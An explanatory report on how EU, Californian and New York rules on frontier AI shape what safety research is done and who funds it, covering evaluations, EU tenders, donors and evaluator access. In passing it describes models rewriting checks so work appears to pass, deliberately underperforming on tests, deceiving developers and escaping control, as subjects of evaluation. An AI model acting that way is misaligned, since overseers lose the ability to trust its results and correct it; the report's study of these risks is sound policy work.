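# How regulation changes what AI safety researchers work on and who pays for it

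## Why regulators need safety research

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. For most of the field's short history, its researchers worked in universities, small non-profits and a few AI companies, and governments had little legal use for their findings. But the European Union and California now require the companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, to assess and manage large-scale risks, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The companies need methods for meeting these duties, and officials need methods for checking compliance. Both are examples of *regulatory demand*, the need for research, tests or expert labour that a law, code, official accord or government body creates.

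### The kinds of research

Much of the safety research regulators need is *evaluation*, the structured testing of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing.

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the UK government's AI Security Institute took that name in February 2025, describes a common format. Testers hide a "flag" in a computer system for the model to find. Scoring is automatic because the model either finds the flag or fails. Results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. If testers do this badly, a dangerous model will get a low score.

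A *propensity evaluation* looks at how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. A model may be able to break into a bank's computers but never try to. To test propensity, an evaluator might set a programming task that is impossible to complete without cheating, then watch whether the model reports that it failed or rewrites the checks so that its work appears to pass. A *safeguard evaluation* tests the protections around a model, for instance by having a chemist spend a week trying to get a nerve-agent recipe out of a chatbot trained to refuse.

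Alignment research instead aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of it involves training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, and might look for a pattern of activity that appears when the model writes something false despite having the correct information. Theorists use mathematics and argument to study questions such as under what assumptions a goal-directed machine would let its operators switch it off. Alignment research overlaps with evaluation, because an evaluator can use an interpretability tool to find out whether a model has recognised a test. But some of this work, *longer-horizon alignment research*, concerns future, more capable AI and is not expected to help with complying with any current law.

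### From legal text to decision

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that puts a model on the market, and a general-purpose model can do many different tasks. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most powerful of these models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

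Police can enforce a speed limit because they have a number and a device that measures speed. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk provides neither, so nobody can test a model against it. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of computing, to train a model. That figure determines which companies must meet the law's systemic-risk duties, but it is very weak evidence of whether a particular model would help someone attack a power grid. To judge that, someone has to specify the harm, build a test that tracks it and set a *threshold*, a level of measured capability or risk at which a developer or government should act.

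Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Independent experts drafted the code, which is voluntary, and companies can sign it as one way to demonstrate compliance. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

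The Code's description of that risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A signatory has to develop risk scenarios that specify which actors and which barriers. In one scenario, a small criminal gang with no expert hackers might use the model to get into a regional water company's control network. Only someone who knows how such gangs operate can identify the step where they now get stuck, and therefore the help that would matter. The AI Security Institute noted that detailed modelling of this kind often needs highly sensitive information about threat actors, which gives state bodies an advantage over academics.

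Researchers might then test the model with a series of hidden-flag challenges, each matching a step in the gang's route. The Code requires testers to elicit at least as much from the model as the relevant criminals could, and to minimise the chance that it deliberately underperforms. It describes suitable testers as having a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field, and it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The challenges also need to cover several areas of cyber skill, because the AI Security Institute found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas, so a low score in one was weak evidence of low ability in the others.

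If the model solves 60 per cent of the challenges, that figure means little until researchers know how experts score, and how novices score with only a search engine. Researchers must then turn the score into an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. The Code allows the estimate to be a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damages in euros, or simply the word "moderate".

The threshold is the hardest part. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They must also leave a safety margin in case testing fails to bring out the model's full capabilities or the model later improves. Our imaginary company might set its tier at completing the whole intrusion unaided in 25 per cent of attempts, and act at 15 per cent to be safe. The Code does not specify either number. Someone has to judge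 what test score would mean a real advantage for criminals, and there is little scientific evidence to base that judgement on. The AI Security Institute described its own plan to fix in advance which results would cross each threshold as a longer-term ambition.

Managers then decide whether to proceed. A signatory may do so only if it determines that the risks are acceptable; otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add protections as needed and repeat the assessment. If the decision relies on safeguards, the company needs researchers to provide evidence that those safeguards withstand attack. The company explains its reasoning in a report to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the Office finds the information insufficient, it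 can test the model itself. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows it to appoint independent experts and to request access to the model, including source code.

The developer makes most of the choices along this route. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that companies decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no one compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is slightly overstated for companies that sign the Code, which must justify their risk tiers and safety margins in writing. But they use their own criteria, so an official may have no common scale for comparing two companies' reports. Three civil-society groups make a related complaint in an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They argue that because the Act's most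 demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

### What the main instruments require

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties under Article 55: evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and securing the models against theft and intrusion. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already released by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change these dates. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.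 Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission needs people who can judge the answers, and its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) introduces a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

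The Code of Practice also requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluation, elicitation, risk modelling and risk estimation. The European Commission's text defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so a researcher who publishes a better test can raise what the Code requires of a company. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or a genuine search finds nobody qualified. Because of the second exception, a shortage of researchers weakens the requirement. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. The Code gives examples, such as access to a model's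 internal activations and its written reasoning, but doesn't specify which of them a given test needs.

The AI Office has been taking such questions to researchers. In July 2026 it consulted experts from 19 organisations on a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. On 27 November it invited proposals on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with employee-like access. The Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions as basic as how long evaluators should stay and what they may publish, although the Office already had enforcement powers by then.

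California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It is milder than its predecessor, which the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the law's main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The heaviest obligations fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The framework draws on safety research because it must explain how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, as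 Latham & Watkins summarizes. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) adds that the company must be more open about how it defines and assesses its thresholds. The law lets the company choose those thresholds but requires it to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", in the words of the bill digest that CalMatters publishes. Researchers write much of the material from which such a consensus forms. The law's main weakness is in checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

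New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law. The final version requires developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers" (Davis Polk, 2026). Legislators first defined that category by computing power and later by revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is easier to audit but is an even weaker measure of danger. The act depends on much the same research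 as California's law, but it also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. Because the department regulates banks and insurers, it will presumably have to borrow the expertise to write specific rules about catastrophic AI risk.

The European rules create research work for outside evaluators and for scientists who advise the regulator. The American state laws address the same broad concern, but they mostly create work for the companies' own staff.

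### Who does the work, and at what cost

Four groups do or fund the safety research that regulators need. Public institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart in the Commerce Department, test models and develop methods, and governments also buy research under contract. Developers have the models and employ many of the people who understand them. Third-party evaluators, such as Apollo Research, are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. Philanthropic funders can support research that has no customer.

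The legal texts give some reason to think that demand from regulators puts neglected research to use. Loss of control is one of the four risks that the Code requires companies to assess, and the European Commission's list of relevant propensities includes misalignment with human intent, power-seeking and collusion between models. Ten years ago these were topics for specialists. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. Its examples of safety measures include techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour.

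The same document also shows how demand could narrow the field. Risk tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though companies may also include propensities. The techniques closest to alignment research appear only as examples that a company may choose, and a company can satisfy the chapter with filters, refusals and restricted access if those make the risk acceptable. Companies with a deadline need researchers who can score a model's hacking skill, but none of these laws creates an obvious demand for theoretical work on why trained systems acquire the goals they do.

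That imbalance harms alignment work if regulation draws on people and money that would otherwise have gone to it. If regulation instead brings new people and money into safety research, alignment work loses nothing and may gain better tests.

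## Government contracts and grants for safety research

The most direct way for a government to get safety research is to pay for it, and the EU AI Office has good reason to. Its safety unit has a little over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They must judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, escape its developer's control or manipulate its users on a large scale, and very few regulators employ specialists in all of these areas.

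In 2025 the European Commission therefore put much of the work out to tender. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the total as €9.08 million, but by the time bidding opened in July, the Commission's 2025 call estimated the value at €9.33 million. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

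### What the AI Office is buying

The tender has six lots, each open to separate bids. In the forum post *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025), an adviser at the procurement company Tendery.ai listed each lot's budget and urged safety researchers to apply.

| Lot | Subject | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: help with making or using such weapons | €1.8m |
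| 2 | Cyber offence: finding security holes, writing hacking tools, scaling up attacks | €2m |
| 3 | Loss of control: systems that become too autonomous, deceptive or hard to control | €1.8m |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation: persuasive conversation or deceptive advice that leads to harm | €1.2m |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks: discrimination, threats to free speech or health, and similar harms at scale | €1.2m |
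| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface: software for testing models that act in browsers and operating systems | €1.08m |

The first four lots match the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must examine. The lot for loss of control has the same budget as the lot for weapons of mass destruction.

The European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists a set of tasks common to the five risk lots. A contractor starts by holding several workshops with the AI Office. Together they produce a risk model, an account of how a harm could come about, along with specific scenarios and thresholds. For the CBRN lot, one scenario might involve a biology graduate with little laboratory experience trying to grow a dangerous virus. The threshold might be the point at which a model gives better advice on failed experiments than a trained virologist.

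Then the contractor builds tests for those scenarios. The new tests are "private to the Commission", which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The contractor also fits existing public evaluations into the same framework, and writes a reference procedure and a reporting template so that officials can assess every model the same way. If this works, the AI Office will have a common scale, which it now lacks.

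The contractor also assesses models at the Office's request. Its assessments include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards as a malicious user might, and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Throughout the contract, the contractor briefs officials on new models, incidents, mitigations and elicitation techniques. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability, so a bad result on one of the contractor's tests could eventually contribute to a model's withdrawal from the European market.

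The sixth lot is mostly engineering. Its contractor supplies software, support for cloud infrastructure and a method for running many kinds of benchmarks (standardised tests), especially complex ones in which the model acts as an agent.

### Who won the contracts

FAR.AI, a non-profit that began work in 2022, leads the CBRN consortium. It started in technical safety research and became known for its work on adversarial robustness, the study of inputs that make AI systems fail, including systems that outperform every human at their task. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN expertise and Equistamp for evaluation engineering.

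SecureBio (2026) says that for its share of the work, it will spend three years adapting its existing tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and writing new ones where existing ones cover too little. It will also measure how human experts score on the tests for comparison.

The contract is small for its lead contractor, FAR.AI, which secured more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025, mainly from philanthropic funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The CBRN lot had a budget of €1.8 million for six organisations over three years. An equal split would give each of them €100,000 a year, perhaps enough for one researcher. FAR.AI presumably values the contract more for the chance to influence how the AI Act works than for the income. Donors had already paid for most of the expertise the Commission was hiring.

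The same donors were also paying FAR.AI to expand. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, continue its work on robustness and deception, and open a technical governance division to develop ways of verifying developers' safety claims. This is only one organisation, but it planned to expand government-facing work alongside technical safety research rather than in place of it.

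The Commission hired METR, Equistamp and Epoch AI in late 2025 to work on loss of control, according to The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026). METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, Equistamp stress-tests AI for weaknesses that people could misuse, and Epoch AI tracks developments in the field. METR had previously piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It therefore brings the Commission inside knowledge of how developers work, but it has also worked closely with some of the companies the Commission supervises.

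Capgemini, the French IT services company, announced on 5 November 2026 that the Commission had chosen it to lead the consortium for the cyber contract, which covers cyber risk from advanced AI. Its partners are the consulting firm Wavestone and France's national metrology and testing laboratory, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Capgemini will model emerging risks, build evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and assess models on demand. Models' hacking skills improve by the month, but the announcement came more than 14 months after bidding closed and three months after the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

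Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, won the contract for the sociotechnical work. It had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). It is working with the research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, two consultancies, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. FAR.AI is a subcontractor responsible for red-teaming in the work on harmful manipulation. FAR.AI's announcement does not name the lead contractor, and none of the winners' announcements names the supplier of the agentic interface.

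The Tendery.ai adviser had warned that EU tenders for AI work usually go to "the same standard consultants", who know the paperwork and win by default. The adviser's company sells help with bids, so the warning was also marketing, and the results only partly support it. Consultancies lead on cyber and sociotechnical risk, where they could point to related experience. Safety organisations won the two lots where few consultancies have such experience. Two of these organisations also hold more than one role: Equistamp works on CBRN risk and loss of control, and FAR.AI works on CBRN risk and manipulation. The Commission is drawing on a small pool of specialists, and each new contract takes up time they could spend on other safety research.

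### Donors who fund what the regulator needs

Philanthropists have funded work for the AI Office. In *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' donations, lists five grants totalling about $1.16 million. About 60 per cent went to evaluations of manipulation that the grantees were preparing for the AI Office.

FAR.AI's Integrity Team received $500,000 from Founders Pledge for the evaluations it is developing for the AI Office's manipulation consortium. The team had already created the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model will try to talk someone into a harmful belief or act. It found that Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would try to persuade users to endorse it. After FAR.AI reported the problem, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those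 topics by more than 50 percentage points. Apart Research, another non-profit, received $200,000 for a six-month task force to produce metrics that the AI Office could use once its enforcement powers began.

Founders Pledge argues that these powers would achieve little without good tests. Google was the only major developer to track manipulation as a formal capability in its published safety framework, the AI Office lacked the staff to fill the gap, and the non-profits that could fill it needed money before the deadline. The argument is reasonable, but it means donors are subsidising a regulator. The two grants add up to roughly half of the manipulation lot's public budget. If the Commission had paid the full cost of the tests, Founders Pledge could have spent the $700,000 on something else.

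We can't tell whether that would have been alignment research. The fund's other grants went to a data standard for evaluation results, a British think tank and a network that coordinates AI policy groups, so its priorities were already close to those of government. The official deadline seems to have affected the timing and topic of the two manipulation grants more than it affected the donor's general direction.

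### Contracts and partnerships elsewhere

Before the EU hired SecureBio, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre had awarded it a contract for biological evaluations. The centre was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The US and the EU disagree about how to regulate AI, but both hired SecureBio for much the same tests.

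The centre works with Scale AI, a company that builds data and testing tools, under a different arrangement called a cooperative research and development agreement. Under these agreements, a federal laboratory and a company do research together, and the government can contribute staff, facilities and expertise but cannot pay the company. Scale announced the partnership in February 2025 and released the partnership's first product, a benchmark named DualChem, on 28 October 2026.

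The chemistry benchmark DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. The questions are ambiguous because the same process could make a useful material or a dangerous one, while earlier chemistry benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered around half the questions correctly. The best model scored about 67 per cent.

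The researchers also looked at what models did after recognising a risk. The models did not refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often than others, though one would expect a careful model to do so. They usually answered even questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. The government had wanted a measure of chemical risk, but the research also exposed a flaw in how models weigh harm against usefulness, which is a problem for alignment researchers too.

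Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests "over and over again" for any field officials cared about. A company might work unpaid on such a partnership because it demonstrates the company's services to a customer with a very large budget. Scale therefore has little commercial reason to study a problem that no agency has raised.

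Britain's AI Security Institute buys evaluations too. Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's register of public contracts, lists a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The institute wanted to "massively increase" the number of evaluations in its collection. In July 2025, after receiving 18 bids, it hired a partner to research and evaluate models' cyber skills and ability to act autonomously (Find Tender, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*). Bidders were evidently easier to find there than the shortage of specialists in Brussels would suggest, though the number of bids doesn't measure their quality.

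Some of the institute's grants have little to do with testing models. It awarded 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for research on what happens when society depends on AI, for instance in hospitals and energy grids, as Cummings (2026) reported in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*. Its largest grant programme is even less related to regulators' immediate needs.

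### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a group of public, philanthropic and corporate backers. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 awards and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. This total is more than three times the value of the EU tender, and the money is for alignment research itself.

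The institute's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, gives priority to two problems. The first is how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, which researchers often call "control". The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions, which is alignment in its narrow sense.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, then invited 101 full proposals. They helped these applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also get computing power and advice from the institute's alignment team.

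Few of the projects the institute describes would help a company meet a compliance deadline. The non-profit LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk that it pursues a hidden aim. A separate part tracks where information came from and how far to trust it. LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

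The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour. Part of their project concerns how a developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which may offer ways to influence its conduct that don't exist with human employees, who can't be made to forget a conversation. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but researchers can't predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. The Stanford team's method follows a known probability distribution, and the team will test whether this lets them steer training towards aligned solutions.

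Canada funds four more projects through the scheme, each with $165,000 for one year and a possible second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Three concern game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents, corrective training for models that resist it, and the use of simulated physics data to study how models learn. The fourth counts as alignment research, but regulators could use its results more directly. Bei Jiang, at the University of Alberta, is adapting statistical methods for rare events to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Brooks explains that without such estimates, nobody can compare models on these failures or set standards for them.

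No rule requires any of this. Developers voluntarily cooperate with the institute's tests of their models, and nobody has to apply what the grantees discover. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives two reasons for the spending. The first is economic: people will not adopt AI they don't trust, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says that alignment research "tackles this head-on". This doesn't explain grants in learning theory well, because a government that mainly wanted to reassure the public would do better to pay for visible safety checks on the chatbots people already use.

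The second reason, security, fits the portfolio better. The government warns that more powerful models could act in ways that are hard to anticipate or control. An evaluation can alert ministers to such a model, but if no one knows how to make it safe, they can only try to keep it off the market or accept the danger. Other countries may release similar models anyway. A security body that takes loss of control seriously therefore has a reason to fund solutions as well as evaluations. The UK institute can also do this more easily than the AI Office, because it doesn't have to enforce a statute on a fixed date.

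OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company argues that developers are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams can explore theoretical ideas outside any company's plans. Some of those ideas would matter most if today's methods stop working on more capable systems. OpenAI says it has no influence on which projects are selected and that its money allows more of the vetted proposals to go ahead.

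The Alignment Project is good evidence that a government body can create demand for longer-term research. It is weaker evidence of how much new money governments bring, because the £27 million includes contributions from Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and other private backers, some of whom would probably have funded safety research anyway. The government also made it easier for others to give, because it had a respected institution, staff who could judge proposals and a queue of good applications.

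### How the form of the funding steers research

A public contract usually fixes its outputs in advance. The AI Office's contractors must deliver risk models, tests, templates and briefings. After a year, a contractor might find that researchers do not understand deception in AI models well enough to measure it. The most useful response might be to drop the test and study the underlying problem, but the contractor would still have to deliver a test. The on-demand services give the Office some flexibility, but the Office decides how to use it. Alignment Project applicants also had to present a plan and a case for how their work would lead to results, but they chose their own research questions.

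Time limits have the same effect. The UK contract for the evaluation fund started on 21 October 2024 and ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year. In just over five months, a team can adapt a test or write one on a familiar subject, but it can't do much to establish what the test should measure. Apart Research's task force had six months. The EU's CBRN contract runs for three years, which leaves room for expert baselines and several rounds of revision. Even in the Alignment Project, the Canadian grants guarantee only one year, which is very short for theoretical work.

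Secrecy is harder to judge because there are good reasons for it. Fenkell points out that models learn from widely available tests and then do misleadingly well on them, so Scale keeps DualChem's data out of circulation. A detailed set of questions about weapons could also help someone who wants to build one. But secrecy prevents other scientists from finding mistakes in a test, and a young researcher who spends three years on private tools may have few publications. Partial disclosure helps, and Scale has published its overall findings. One of the smaller Founders Pledge grants, $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, supports a public dashboard based on a common format for recording results, which the US testing centre has adopted. The format addresses the problem of the same model getting different scores on the same benchmark because testers did not record the conditions.

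Eligibility rules determine who can take part. The Tendery.ai adviser estimated that an organisation with fewer than 15 people would need a partner to bid for the EU work, and that any bidder would need to cite at least one significant earlier project. Location proved less of an obstacle than researchers might have feared, since METR and Equistamp are both American. The track record requirement probably matters more. An organisation that has already built evaluations can use them to win a contract to build more, while a group of theorists without that record would struggle to qualify even for the loss-of-control lot. The Alignment Project, by contrast, invited applications from people who had never worked on alignment.

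## The market for outside evaluators and auditors

Governments, AI developers and donors all pay for outside testing, with donors funding a good deal of it. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to use independent evaluators for most high-risk models, and several American politicians want stricter requirements. How much the public learns from this testing will depend on who pays the evaluators and what developers let them see.

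### How evaluators earn their living

METR, one of the groups the European Commission hired to work on loss of control, runs mainly on donations. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though they have given it free access and computing credits. Its staff therefore don't have to worry about losing a client's fees, but they still depend on developers for access. Nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.

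Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, also started with donations. SecureBio is a non-profit too, but it sells biological evaluations to governments on both sides of the Atlantic.

Irregular and Gray Swan are businesses. Irregular tests models for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, measuring how well the models can hack and how well they resist attack. In September 2025 it announced $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, sells software that protects AI systems and runs competitions with cash prizes for breaking models' safeguards.

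Venture capital can fund a large research team before an evaluator has customers, but investors expect the company to grow. There are very few frontier developers, so an evaluator that wants thousands of customers has to sell to ordinary businesses that use AI. A bank, for example, will pay to learn whether its chatbot leaks account details, but it has much less reason to pay for a study of whether some future model might resist its operators.

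Organisations that specialise in audits are newer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an industry of them, in which outsiders would use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, leads AVERI, a non-profit that designs and promotes such audits but does not plan to sell them. His co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo, as well as people from UL Solutions, an established product-testing company, and the AI Underwriting Company, which links audits to insurance. Brundage and his co-authors expect investors and insurers, as well as regulators, to want audits, since all of them need to know whether the safeguards a company advertises exist.

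Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give outside evaluators access to confidential information through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

### Who funds the evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, maps the visible part of the market. It traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, to the organisation that performed it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, which leaves about 166 for outside organisations, or slightly more than two per system card.

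The same outside evaluators appear in the system cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of their funding comes largely from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain.

The 68 per cent figure is a share of evaluations, not of money or effort, so an automated quiz may count for as much as a month of laboratory trials with human volunteers. Developers also decide what goes into a system card, so the map would not include an outside evaluation that a company left out because it was embarrassing. The researchers note that they could trace only what evaluators and funders disclose, so any undisclosed payments from developers would make the conflicts of interest worse than the map shows.

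Developers know their models best and can test them throughout training, so a high internal share isn't bad in itself. I worry more about the concentration of outside funders than the internal share alone would justify.

If one large donor loses interest in a risk, several evaluators may have to drop it at once. When two evaluators share a funder and both test for bioweapons risks but not for subtler failures, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

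### What access allows an evaluator to conclude

An evaluator's findings also depend on what the developer lets it examine. The Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access, which can mean current best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose a concrete level of access for each standard. Their levels cover access to the model and information about it, with time for testing considered separately.

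| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching standard in the Code | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | Best practice | Basic assurance and detection of vulnerabilities |
| AL2 | Grey-box: limited view of the model's internals | Substantial | State of the art | More targeted tests and better elicitation |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | Probably the most accurate risk assessment |

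Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could plan an attack on a hospital's computers, but can test only the released product. The model will probably refuse, and the evaluator then can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter is blocking the answer. Because the product is already released, anyone who can get past the filter may already be using the model.

When an evaluator has black-box access before release, the developer can supply a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If this version plans the attack, the evaluator has found a dangerous capability, but if it fails, the evaluator can conclude only that these tests, with this much effort, did not elicit the capability. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, because it may show that the model understood the task and deliberately did badly.

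Grey-box access can include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. A model that assigned the correct command a high probability but produced a different one is closer to succeeding than a model that assigned it almost none, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show the difference. Substantial information about the developer's own tests also lets the evaluator look for problems those tests missed.

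White-box access allows the evaluator to retrain the model on examples of successful attacks. If a little training makes the model competent at hacking, the original low score was misleading. The evaluator can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is performing below its ability. Failing to find the capability still doesn't prove that it doesn't exist, but the evaluator has ruled out many more ways of having missed it.

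Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when capabilities change drastically or a release decision depends on the result. This is sensible but circular, because someone, usually the developer, must judge how large the jump is before deciding how much access evaluators need to measure it.

Time matters as much as access for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In a week, a team can run its existing tests but will struggle to investigate a strange result, fix a faulty test and run everything again. A company that kept to the Code's 20 business days would give evaluators roughly four times as long.

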